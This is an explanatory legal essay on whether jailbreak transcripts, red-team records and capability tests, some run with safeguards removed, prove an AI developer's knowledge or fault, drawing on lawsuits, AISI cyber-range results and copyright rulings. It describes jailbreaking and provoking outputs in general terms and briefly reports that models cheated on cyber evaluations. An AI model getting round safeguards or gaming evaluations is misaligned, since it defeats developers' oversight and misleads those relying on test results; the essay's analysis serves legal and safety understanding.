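# Does Showing That an AI Model Can Be Made to Produce Harmful Output Prove Its Developer's Knowledge or Fault?

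## Elicitation evidence and the kinds of fault it is used to prove

Elicitation evidence is a record that an AI model produced harmful output, or showed a harmful capability, when someone tried to make it do so. Elicitation is the trying. A tester may word requests cleverly, give the model extra tools, train it further or take off the protections that its developer added. People who sue AI companies offer such records as proof of what a company knew or should have known, and the reasoning runs roughly like this:

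1. When someone tried, the model produced X.
2. So the developer knew, or should have known, that the model could produce X.
3. So the developer knew, or should have known, that users would get X from it and that harm would follow.
4. So the developer is to blame for the harm.

A test shows what a model did on a given day, so proving what people at the company knew, usually at an earlier date, takes more evidence. How much more depends on who ran the test, when they ran it and what kind of claim the plaintiff has brought.

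Several American courts are now considering versions of this argument. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. According to Florida Phoenix's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026), the state presented ChatGPT's rollout alongside tragedies in which the chatbot had some part, including the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, and argued that OpenAI should have known the damage its product would cause. The Daily Herald reported that the complaint also cites a study by Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist, who posed as a teenage girl and told an AI chatbot that she was hearing voices and thinking of going out into the woods. The chatbot responded favorably to the idea of a trip for two. This exchange is relevant to OpenAI's knowledge only if the chatbot was OpenAI's, or similar enough that the company should have recognized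 the same risk in its own, and only if the company could have learned of the result before the injuries in the case.

Eight more states filed coordinated suits against OpenAI in October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that the complaints allege some of the company's guardrails are easy to circumvent, and also include warnings from whistleblowers and other insiders. An insider's warning that reached the people in charge is usually better evidence of knowledge than a weak guardrail, because it shows what they had heard and not just how the product behaves. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026).

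### What testers do to a model

A language model is a program that uses patterns learned from a very large amount of text to write replies to users. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build one. In pre-training, the developer trains the model on billions or trillions of examples, adjusting its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for instance by rewarding the answers that people prefer. The developer then puts the model into a product with a chat window, web access and filters. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with other software.

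If an ordinary program has a function that wipes a hard disk, that is good evidence that somebody wanted it there, because somebody had to write it. Developers don't write a language model's answers themselves, and Bengio and colleagues note that some capabilities arise unexpectedly in training and are hard to predict even with full information about the training setup. So the presence of a harmful capability is poor evidence that anyone intended it. It is better evidence that the developer should have looked for it, since developers know that text from the internet contains harmful material, and some filter their training data for that reason.

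Safeguards are the measures developers take to stop harmful use: training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring use and banning accounts. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

Red-teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. For AI, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) gives a working definition of structured testing to identify flaws and vulnerabilities, typically in a controlled environment and with the developer's collaboration. Developers use the findings to build safeguards (Stanford HAI, *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?*, 2023). A competent red team should therefore record many successful attacks, and a company that has recorded none may not have looked very hard.

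A capability evaluation instead measures what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues describe harmful capability evaluations as tests for particularly dangerous knowledge or skills, such as the ability to aid in cyberattacks. Evaluators often run them with safeguards reduced or removed, because a refusal would hide the skill they want to measure. A related design, the uplift study, compares people who have the model with people who have only, say, an internet connection. The difference between the groups, called uplift, is how much the model improves a person's ability to do harm. Most capability tests don't make this comparison. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues point out in *Reality Check* (2025) that these tests capture a system's immediate outputs, not what people then do with those outputs.

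Developers produce much of this evidence themselves, because they need it to decide whether and how to release a model. They commonly publish some of it in a "system card", a document that describes how they trained and tested the system. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A plaintiff can present such a statement as an admission that the company saw the danger, while the company can present it as proof that it acted. Both may be right, since the statement can be evidence of what the company knew and also of the care it took.

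Other groups test for different reasons. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, want to tell officials what malicious users could do with a model. Outside researchers want to publish or to get a flaw fixed, and some are paid through a company's bug bounty programme. They usually have less access than the company's staff, though Bengio and colleagues note that they can find things insiders miss. Journalists want to show readers how a product behaves. Plaintiffs' lawyers want to win, so they have a strong incentive to present the worst transcript and leave out the unremarkable ones.

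Test results and complaints can also affect what a company knows from the time it receives them. In December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026), 42 attorneys general wrote to more than a dozen technology companies about chatbots' flattering and delusional outputs. In the letter, which the Iowa Attorney General posted, they quoted chatbot replies that assured users of their sanity, and described conversations with child-registered accounts that involved grooming, support for suicide and encouragement of violence. A company that has read such a letter will struggle to claim later that it did not know such things happened.

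### The ladder of mental states

Complaints often run together two different accusations, that a developer knew of a danger and that it should have known. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, describes a cyberattack that July on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, by AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models. California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment. Foreseeability depends on what a reasonable company would have anticipated, so it needs different proof from knowledge, which depends on what OpenAI itself was aware of.

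Lawyers rank states of mind by how blameworthy they are. For crimes, the standard ranking is in the *Model Penal Code*, a template for state criminal statutes that the American Law Institute issued in 1962. Its drafters wanted legislatures to replace words like "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning, with four defined terms: purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* lists them in that order, from most to least culpable. The Pennsylvania General Assembly adopted the scheme nearly word for word in its *General requirements of culpability*, with "intentionally" in place of "purposely". Civil courts use a longer and looser list.

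*Foreseeability* is the lowest standard. A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable firm would have anticipated that general kind of harm. If a firm leaves its cars unlocked overnight with the keys inside, it is foreseeable that someone will take one and crash it, even if nobody at the firm thought of it. Strictly speaking, foreseeability is not a mental state, because it does not depend on what the firm actually thought.

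*Constructive knowledge* is what a firm had reason to know, whether or not it knew it. If an outside garage writes to warn a firm that the brakes on one of its cars are failing, and the manager leaves the letter unopened, a court can treat the firm as though the manager had read it.

*Actual knowledge* is what the firm, through its staff, was in fact aware of, and it can be general or specific. A clerk at a car-hire desk knows in general that a few of the thousands of customers she serves each year will drive drunk. She has specific knowledge when she smells whisky on the man in front of her and can tell he is drunk. Nobody would close down the car-hire trade because a few customers will drink, but most people would blame the clerk if she handed that man the keys. Much of the dispute over AI concerns this difference, because a developer's tests can show that somebody could misuse the model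 but hardly ever show who will.

*Wilful blindness* means believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it. The clerk is wilfully blind if she is almost certain that the customer is drunk and deliberately avoids looking up as she hands over the keys. Courts commonly treat this as knowledge, but require more than mere suspicion. The *Model Penal Code* similarly treats awareness of a high probability as enough, unless the person actually believes that the fact is not so.

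*Recklessness* means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, as the manager does if he opens the garage's letter and still rents the car out on a busy Saturday. The code ranks this below knowledge, because a person who causes a result knowingly must be aware that it is practically certain, and the manager is aware only of a risk. But general knowledge that some harm will happen somewhere does not amount to recklessness either, because the risk must also be one that the benefits of going ahead cannot justify.

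*Intent*, the most serious kind of fault, means that the person consciously aimed to cause the harm. The manager would have intent if he gave the car with bad brakes to a business rival because he wanted the rival to crash.

Under the code, proof of a higher state satisfies a requirement for a lower one, so a prosecutor who proves intent has also proved recklessness. Proof of a lower state does not establish a higher one, and elicitation evidence tends not to prove the higher states. If a developer's own red team got a model to give instructions for a poison before release, the record proves the developer actually knew the model could do so. If an outside researcher first got those instructions a year after a poisoning, the record shows that the model had a weakness on the day of the test. The plaintiff must still show that the weakness existed earlier and that reasonable testing would have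 found it. Neither record shows that the company wanted anyone to be poisoned.

### Which claims need which state of mind

Florida brought product liability, negligence and deceptive practices claims in the same suit, Claims Journal (2026) reported. Plaintiffs combine such claims partly because they differ in what plaintiffs must prove about the defendant's state of mind, so evidence too weak for one may be enough for another. The table is a rough guide to US law, whose details vary by state and statute.

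| Claim | What the claimant or prosecutor must prove about the developer's state of mind |
|---|---|
| Strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity | Nothing |
| Product defect | Nothing for some defects and in some states; elsewhere, that the risk was foreseeable |
| Negligence | That this general kind of harm was foreseeable (careless conduct is a separate requirement) |
| Deceptive trade practices | Often nothing for a court order; sometimes more for civil penalties |
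| Punitive damages on top of a tort claim | Usually recklessness or something worse |
| Aiding and abetting a tort | Knowledge of the user's wrong, together with substantial help |
| Contributory copyright infringement | Intent that users infringe; knowing that some will is not enough |
| Aiding and abetting a crime | Intent to help the crime succeed |
| Making or supplying tools for crime | Whatever the statute specifies, commonly knowledge or intent |

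Strict liability requires no proof of knowledge or fault. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), someone who keeps wild animals or stores explosives in a populated area may have to pay for any resulting harm, however careful they were. Courts are hesitant to extend strict liability to other activities. Product liability is often called strict liability too, but van der Merwe and colleagues describe it as a mix of standards, some of them close to negligence. Even where the developer's state of mind is irrelevant, a plaintiff can use elicitation evidence to show how the product behaves.

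Elicitation evidence is less useful for proving claims about helping someone else do wrong. Stanford HAI compares such claims to *Twitter v. Taamneh*, in which the Supreme Court held that social media companies were not liable for helping the terrorist group ISIS. Part of the difficulty was showing that the companies knew their platforms were aiding the particular attack. A plaintiff suing over a chatbot would face the same difficulty, and jailbreak transcripts would not help much because they concern what any user might do.

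### From complaint to verdict

Much of what the public hears about these cases comes from complaints, which give only one side's account. California makes its factual allegations about OpenAI "based on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that the plaintiff believes them but may not have first-hand evidence.

A defendant usually begins by filing a motion to dismiss, called a demurrer in California's state courts, which asks the judge to end the case early. The judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would give the plaintiff a legal claim. Suppose a plaintiff alleges that a developer's staff watched the model coach a tester through a suicide and released it anyway. The judge must accept this allegation at this stage, even if no such test ever happened. If she denies the motion, she has decided only that the allegations would be worth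 a trial if the plaintiff can prove them, so it is a mistake to cite her ruling as a finding that the developer knew of the danger.

In discovery, the next stage, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. This stage often matters most for elicitation evidence, because the plaintiff may finally get the internal red-team reports, the messages about them and the dates. Before discovery, an outsider's jailbreak may support only an argument about what the company should have known. If the documents include a bug ticket for the same problem that an engineer closed months before the injury, the plaintiff could also argue that the company actually knew.

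After discovery, either side can ask for summary judgment. The judge now looks at evidence instead of allegations, and decides the case without a trial if there is no genuine dispute about any fact that matters. Any remaining issues go to trial, where a jury, or sometimes the judge, finds the facts. In most civil cases the plaintiff has to show that her account is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

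Van der Merwe and colleagues note that the vast majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment, and that a final judgment can take years or even decades. For a new technology, courts therefore issue many early rulings on what plaintiffs have alleged but make few findings on what developers knew.

A careful judge who meets elicitation evidence in such a case can take the questions in this order:

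1. What did the test show, about which version of the model and with which safeguards in place?
2. Did ordinary users get the same output, or would they have needed the tester's skill and persistence?
3. Was this kind of misuse foreseeable, and did the developer take reasonable care against it?
4. Was the product defective, whatever care the developer took?
5. What did the developer's staff in fact know, and when?
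6. If the claim is that the developer helped someone else infringe copyright, commit a tort or commit a crime, does the law demand more than knowledge?
7. Did the capability cause this injury, or would the user have done the same without the model?
8. May the jury see the test results, and for what purpose?

In practice, the judge has to decide whether to admit the transcript before the jury hears anything. But the same transcript may be good evidence of a defect and nearly worthless as evidence of intent, so she can't decide until she knows what it is meant to prove.

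## Establishing what a test showed

A judge has to find out how the tester got a harmful output, because the output alone doesn't show this. Instructions for breaking into a company network could have come from a stranger's first question to a free chatbot, or from weeks of work by a government laboratory on a version of the model that the public never had.

Good red teams write much of this down. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, set out the format that Microsoft's red team uses. For each attack the team records the system it tested, the kind of person it was imitating (a scammer, say, or an innocent user), the steps needed to repeat the attack, the weakness that let it work and the harm that could follow. A court also needs to know about effort and rate, which gives this checklist:

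| Fact to establish | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version and product | The injured person may have used a different one |
| Safeguards on, reduced or off | With safeguards off, a test measures what the model can do, which may be far more than the public can get from it |
| Ordinary prompt, jailbreak or further training | Anyone can type an ordinary prompt, but further training takes access and know-how |
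| The tester's skill, time and number of attempts | A flaw that takes an expert a week to find is easier to miss than one that a novice finds in a minute |
| Success rate | One success in three attempts and one in 30,000 can leave identical transcripts |
| Whether the output was correct and usable | A recipe that doesn't work may harm nobody |
| Whether someone else can reproduce it | Otherwise the court has only the tester's word |

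### The version and the product

An attack that works on a bare model may fail against the product built around it, because a separate filter may block the answer. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, add that the company's monitoring and staff matter too, since they can detect and ban a malicious user. Developers layer safeguards so that one failure matters less, an approach the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) covers. But Wang and colleagues point out that a second layer may add nothing if it misses the same requests as the first. A tester who got past the model's refusals has therefore shown a weakness in one layer, and the judge should ask whether the others would have stopped the attack.

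Model versions also change quickly. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a range of harmful requests, in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem stopped AISI from checking the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A plaintiff can use this result to show that the version AISI attacked was vulnerable, but she can't assume that the vulnerability remained for later users. OpenAI also can't cite AISI as having confirmed the fix.

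One model name can also cover several products. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that OpenAI offers a version of GPT-6.2 that refuses fewer hacking requests, but only to security professionals it has approved. A transcript from one of these professionals' accounts is poor evidence of what a member of the public would have seen.

### A test with the safeguards off

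AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) is a useful example because AISI disclosed the test conditions. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network on which testers stage attacks. It imitates the network of a company that does sensitive research. AISI had built a weak route into its earlier ranges for models to find, but it did not build one into Zero Energy. It told each model to gain administrative control of the research systems, and the model had to work out how without human help.

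GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and a technical fault cut off the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median run as 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168. The five-hour figure in the headline *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) comes from the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A lawyer drafting a complaint may also cite only the fastest run, so the defendant should ask for the results of all of them.

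AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and it states that the results do not reflect performance in public deployment. Automated security software protected the network, but no human defenders were watching it. A configuration mistake also gave the models access to internal services that they should have had to break in to reach. Zorz adds that the network was small and had no cloud services or real users.

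This is strong evidence that the models can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-built network, at least from a favorable starting point. It doesn't show whether an ordinary ChatGPT customer could get them to do it, or whether a security team would have detected the attack. AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which uplift studies measure.

Some of these gaps count against OpenAI. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a larger budget or a human guide might have taken the models further. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are therefore weak evidence that it lacks the ability, and AISI notes that more time or different prompting might have changed the outcome. AISI has found elsewhere that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable a model appears. A developer that defends itself by saying "we tested for this and found nothing"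 can expect questions about how thoroughly it tested.

According to Constantin, AISI ran its tests on GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before OpenAI released it. The institute published its report on 1 December, two weeks after the model went on sale. Anyone using the test to prove what OpenAI knew at launch would have to find out when AISI passed on the results.

### Why almost every model yields

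AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. This is partly because people can phrase a request in endless ways, and a developer can test only some of them. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that the larger models in Microsoft's Phi-3 family were generally better at following instructions, which makes them more useful but may also make them easier to jailbreak. If a developer lets people download a model's weights, a little further training is generally enough to break its safeguards, according to Wang and colleagues.

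Repeated attempts make a success more likely, because a model's replies vary from one attempt to the next. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Suppose a careful developer's model produces harmful output in one of every 1,000 attempts on average, and a careless developer's model does so in one of every five. After 5,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is over 99% for the careful developer's model and nearly 100% for the careless developer's.

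Lawyers suing either company could then truthfully tell a court that its model "can be made to" produce the harmful output. Evidence helps decide between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other. Here, a success is about equally likely whether the developer was careful or careless, so success alone is almost no evidence of whether the developer took care.

The effort needed to break a model's safeguards is more informative. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests rose about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours, between two models released six months apart. For hacking, the latest figure is from May 2026, when The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that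 AISI's red team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. It is much harder to argue that a developer barely tried when its safeguards hold off specialists for six hours than when they fail within minutes.

But these are times to *find* a jailbreak, and copying one is much quicker. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that handmade jailbreaks circulate on online forums, so a stranger may be able to use in a minute what took an expert all day. Automation may also cut the expert's time. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. However, a company that hosts its own model can repair the flaw or close the account, so Wang and colleagues consider tests with unlimited attempts unrealistic for such models. The judge should ask whether the company would have banned an ordinary customer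 who behaved as the tester did, and after how many attempts.

Comparing a model with similar ones also helps, if all of them faced the same test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* states that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI chose the requests, so these figures don't measure how often real hackers succeed, but the fall is good evidence that the newer model resists this kind of attack better.

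The newer model is also better at hacking. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that worked with OpenAI on the tests, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A plaintiff could cite these results to argue that OpenAI had released a more dangerous model, and OpenAI could respond with its refusal rates to argue that the model was safer. A court needs both sets of figures, because a more capable model can do more damage each time its safeguards fail.

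Comparing a hosted chatbot with other hosted chatbots of about the same ability is fairer than comparing it with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that AISI found the safeguards of the open-weight models it tested largely ineffective, so almost any hosted chatbot would look well safeguarded next to them.

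### Whether the output would have worked

A transcript can look alarming even though the recipe or program in it may not work. To find out, a chemist has to check a chemical recipe, and somebody has to run an attack program somewhere safe.

Results on long tasks need careful interpretation because a model may complete most of the steps and still fail. In the spring of 2026, AISI reported on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The test showed that the model could take over the simulated network but usually failed to. The 30% success rate is a rough estimate because ten attempts are few, and the data are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

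A tester also has to check how the model got its answer, because a model that passes by cheating may lack the skill the test was supposed to measure. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

The tester should hand over the exact inputs, the settings, the date and the failed attempts so that others can try to reproduce the result. Even then, a repeat may fail because the developer has fixed the problem. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, for instance, describes retesting the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. A failed repeat on the current version doesn't refute a transcript from an earlier one. A fair check requires a preserved copy of the old version with its old safeguards. Usually only the developer has one, so the plaintiff may have to ask for access in discovery.

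### Developers' own risk ratings

Some developers rate how dangerous their models' abilities are. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) rates GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of OpenAI's scale, and "High" for biological and chemical capabilities. AISI says its Zero Energy results support the "Critical" rating, because one of OpenAI's criteria is the ability to devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal.

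For a plaintiff, such a rating is better than a stranger's jailbreak in one way, because it is the company's own dated conclusion. She does not have to argue that the company should have noticed what its model could do. But the rating concerns capability, and OpenAI assesses safeguards under a separate heading of the same card, so "Critical" does not mean that a customer is likely to get a working cyberattack. Ratings are also hard to compare across companies. A rival with no such rating may have a weaker model, a different scale or a less extensive testing programme.

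A less prominent statement in the card may be more useful in court than the rating, because it concerns the safeguards themselves. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the card, lists among the card's highlights that OpenAI adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after seeing regressions in jailbreak resistance. Mowshowitz thinks the change only partly solved the problem. To settle that, a court would want the jailbreak success rates before and after the change, and the date the public got the improved version.

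### The worked case

Fraud is a good example because the harmful text can look ordinary. A bank's real security alert and a criminal's imitation may differ only in the link. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a demonstration in which Microsoft's team connected a jailbroken model to speech software to show how someone could automate a spoken scam. The team recorded the "impact" as a user falling victim to a scam, but this was a potential harm, since the demonstration was only a proof of concept.

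A hypothetical company runs a public chat model that can write fake bank messages asking customers to "confirm" their account details. The company forbids this use and has safeguards against it. Three groups each make 1,000 attempts to get such a message. Each attempt is one conversation, and it succeeds if a fraud investigator judges the message good enough to send.

| Who tried | Safeguards | Successes in 1,000 attempts |
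|---|---|---|
| Experts in attacking AI models | On | 30 |
| Ordinary users with no special training | On | 1 |
| Testers | Removed | 900 |

The groups with safeguards on used the same version as the public, and the testers used the same underlying model. Who ran these tests and when matters to the question of what the company knew, but it doesn't change what the results mean.

The 900 successes show that the model can write bank fraud messages and that the safeguards keep most people who ask from getting them. They don't measure how often the public gets such messages. A complaint alleging that "the model writes bank fraud messages nine times out of ten" would describe a product the company does not offer. If the company had let people download the model, though, the 900 successes would come close to describing real use, because anyone with modest skill could remove the safeguards.

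Comparing the experts' 30 with the 900 suggests that the safeguards stop about 97% of the attempts that would otherwise have worked, if the two groups made similar requests. An expert would need about 33 attempts, on average, for each usable message. A patient criminal with the same skills might manage that in a day if his account stayed open. The test did not measure how many such criminals there are. It also matters whether the experts found 30 different weaknesses or used one weakness 30 times. A single weakness is easier for the company to fix, but until it is fixed, it is also easier for others to copy, and anyone who copied it would succeed far more than 3% of the time.

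The single success by an ordinary user is the closest of the three to everyday use, but its rate is the least certain. One success in 1,000 attempts would fit a true rate as low as about 1 in 40,000 or as high as about 1 in 180, and another 1,000 attempts might well produce none. The rate could also vary by language. Majumdar and colleagues note that most testing processes are limited to English, and safeguards that work in English may do worse in Spanish.

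Even if 1 in 1,000 is exact, it is a rate *per attempt to get a fraud message*, not the share of customers who commit fraud or of conversations that produce a scam. To estimate how many fraud messages the product writes, the court also needs to know how often people ask for them. The model would write about two a month if people asked 2,000 times, and about 2,000 if they asked 2 million times. A criminal can send each message to thousands of people. A laboratory test can't measure the number of requests, but the company's usage records might show it.

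None of the three numbers shows whether the company was careful, because they all come from one model. If the same experts, with the same time and instructions, succeeded 300 times in 1,000 against comparable chatbots, the company's 30 would look good. If they succeeded only 3 times, the company would have to explain what its rivals had done that it hadn't, and the argument would then be about what better safeguards would have cost.

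## Deciding whether a tester's output proves that users did the same

A developer can't be liable for helping a user break the law unless a user actually broke it, so the plaintiff has to prove the user's violation as well as the developer's part in it. A transcript from the plaintiff's own investigator directly shows only what the investigator did. Most of the rulings on whether such a transcript is also evidence of what users did come from copyright cases. A publisher that suspects a chatbot of reproducing its articles can't see other people's conversations, so it prompts the chatbot for the articles itself and submits the results to the court.

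Some plaintiffs don't need a tester's output to prove what a chatbot told a user. A family suing over a suicide may have the dead person's own conversations with the chatbot. A tester's transcripts then matter only for showing that the product behaves the same way with other people.

### A copy that only a lawyer had made

AI companies facing such evidence often cite a 1998 decision about CD-ROMs. West Publishing printed court opinions in bound volumes and claimed copyright in their arrangement. Two rivals, Matthew Bender and HyperLaw, sold opinions on discs in a different order. They wanted to add West's page numbers so that lawyers could cite the printed volumes, and they asked the courts to declare this lawful. West objected that a customer could use the page numbers to find and print the opinions in West's order, recreating a volume.

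In *Matthew Bender & Company, Inc. v. West Publishing Co*, Judge Jacobs (1998), writing for the federal appeals court in New York, agreed that a customer who did this would infringe. But the only person West could name who had done it was its own lawyer. A customer would have to retrieve and print the opinions one at a time, and Jacobs asked who would want to perform "this thankless toil". West also had no evidence that the sellers had encouraged anyone to try. The court upheld summary judgment for the disc makers, partly because the discs had substantial lawful uses.

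A judge can more readily infer that users did what a tester did if they had something to gain from it. West's lawyer had shown that the discs could be used to copy a volume, but West still needed to show that a customer had done so, or at least why one would. Few people want to rebuild a law book page by page, but many would like to read a paywalled article for free, and criminals want convincing fake bank messages.

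### What is enough to start a lawsuit

The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that their chatbots reproduced the publishers' articles. They pleaded contributory infringement in case the courts decided that users, rather than the companies, had made the infringing copies. In *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation*, Judge Sidney Stein of the Southern District of New York refused to dismiss these claims in April 2025. The Times had attached more than 100 pages of outputs to its complaint and alleged "widely publicized" cases of users getting copyrighted text. Stein held that the two together made user infringement plausible. He distinguished *Matthew Bender* because the court there had ruled on summary judgment.

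Stein accepted fewer examples from the Center for Investigative Reporting, which sued separately. It had offered five, and he noted that at least two of them showed how easily a user could infringe.

Stein also held that the companies plausibly had reason to know that users were infringing, but he relied on other allegations for this. The publishers alleged that the press had reported users eliciting copyrighted content, that OpenAI representatives had spoken of disagreements inside the company about copyright, and that the Times had told the companies their tools infringed. Outputs that a plaintiff collects for a complaint would have been weak evidence of reason to know, since the company may never have seen them before the suit. In March 2026 the Supreme Court required intent for contributory infringement, so having reason to know is no longer enough (Ballard Spahr, 2026), but the rulings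 are still useful on how a plaintiff can show what users did.

OpenAI had a strong objection to the Times's examples. In its February 2024 motion to dismiss, it said that the Times had used deceptive prompts that broke OpenAI's terms of use, and had needed tens of thousands of attempts. The Southern District of New York also records the defendants' argument that some prompts quoted substantial parts of the articles. They made that argument against a different claim about the removal of copyright notices, but it also bears on user infringement, because someone who can already paste in much of an article has less need of a chatbot to get the rest.

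Stein didn't decide whether the prompts were fair, because on a motion to dismiss he couldn't favor the defendants' account of the tests over the plaintiffs'. The number of attempts and the full prompts are matters for discovery.

In November 2025 another judge in the same court required less from plaintiffs. Cohere sells the Command models, which can look up web pages before answering. In *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss*, McMahon (2025) let a group of news publishers proceed against the company on 75 examples, all from their own investigators. She held that they did not also have to allege widely publicized infringement by users.

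But these publishers had a better argument that customers would behave as the investigators had. They alleged that the investigators had used "common-sense, natural-language" queries. One was "Tell me about the unknowability of the undecided voter", and Command allegedly replied with eight of the ten paragraphs of a *New Yorker* article, barely altered. Cohere also promoted Command as a way to follow the news, and its free online demo was prefilled with a request to summarize recent technology news, so it would be hard for Cohere to call similar prompts from the investigators unrealistic.

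McMahon also accepted that outsiders can't see this kind of infringement because it happens "behind closed doors". This is a good reason for courts to be lenient with plaintiffs early in a case. The company has the records of what users did, and if courts required plaintiffs to produce those records before discovery, few could sue.

Cohere objected that the investigators had broken its terms of service, which it said no genuine user would do. McMahon thought this was irrelevant to the motion, and noted that Cohere had cited no case in which a court dismissed an infringement claim for that reason. The objection is also factually weak, because people who mean to misuse a product often ignore its terms. How much skill an investigator needed to get the output is a better guide to how many users could have done the same.

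The publishers dropped their contributory claims in July 2026 because of the Supreme Court's decision, according to *Cox Communications decision continues to wipe out contributory infringement claims in lawsuits* (2026), a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright cases.

In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed music publishers' claims that Anthropic was responsible for users who obtained song lyrics from its Claude models. ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported that the complaint contained no specific allegations that third parties had infringed, or that Anthropic knew they had. The judge let the publishers amend their complaint, and in October 2025 she allowed the new version to proceed, in a ruling that also dealt with Anthropic's safeguards. The first complaint seems to have failed where the Times's survived because it said nothing specific about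 real users, while the Times could point to press reports of them.

### Europe: a trial in London and two judgments in Munich

The English High Court had to decide what users had done, because *Getty Images v. Stability AI* went to trial. Getty, a photograph agency, sued Stability, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty complained, among other things, that some generated pictures infringed its trade marks by carrying versions of its watermarks. Stability called Getty's examples contrived, because the prompts closely followed the captions of Getty's photographs.

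According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Reflections on Judge McMahon's denial of partial motion to dismiss*, the judge who decided Getty's case in November 2025 treated the outputs of a claimant's investigators as weaker evidence than infringement by users in normal use. Getty won on a few watermarks from early versions of the model, but lost on later versions because it had not shown that anyone in the UK had generated a watermark with them. The judge described her findings of infringement as historic and extremely limited in scope. Getty later got permission to appeal on a separate copyright question, whether the model itself counts as an infringing copy.

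A Munich court reached a very different result a week later because its decision did not depend on any user having infringed. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. Nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained its models on them. GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT for the words of each song by its title, then for the chorus and the verses, with web search off so that the text had to come from the model. OpenAI argued that the lawyers had provoked the outputs. LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) rejected this argument.

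OpenAI had written a riddle to show how a user can provoke an output. It consisted of 13 small questions, such as another word for "without breath" and the product of six and six, with an instruction to join the answers into a sentence. The model's response contained lines from two of the songs. The court thought this example helped GEMA. A user who writes such a riddle has to know the lyrics already and feed them in piece by piece, whereas GEMA's lawyers had supplied little more than a title.

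LG München I accepted that a user who provokes an output might become responsible for it instead of the operator. But a user who asks a simple question only triggers the copying. OpenAI had chosen the training data and designed and trained the models, so the court treated OpenAI as the one who copied. GEMA also relied on the songwriters' right to control whether the public can access their work. For this, it was enough that users *could* retrieve the lyrics, whether or not anyone did. The lawyers' transcripts proved that users could, so the court did not need to infer anything about other customers.

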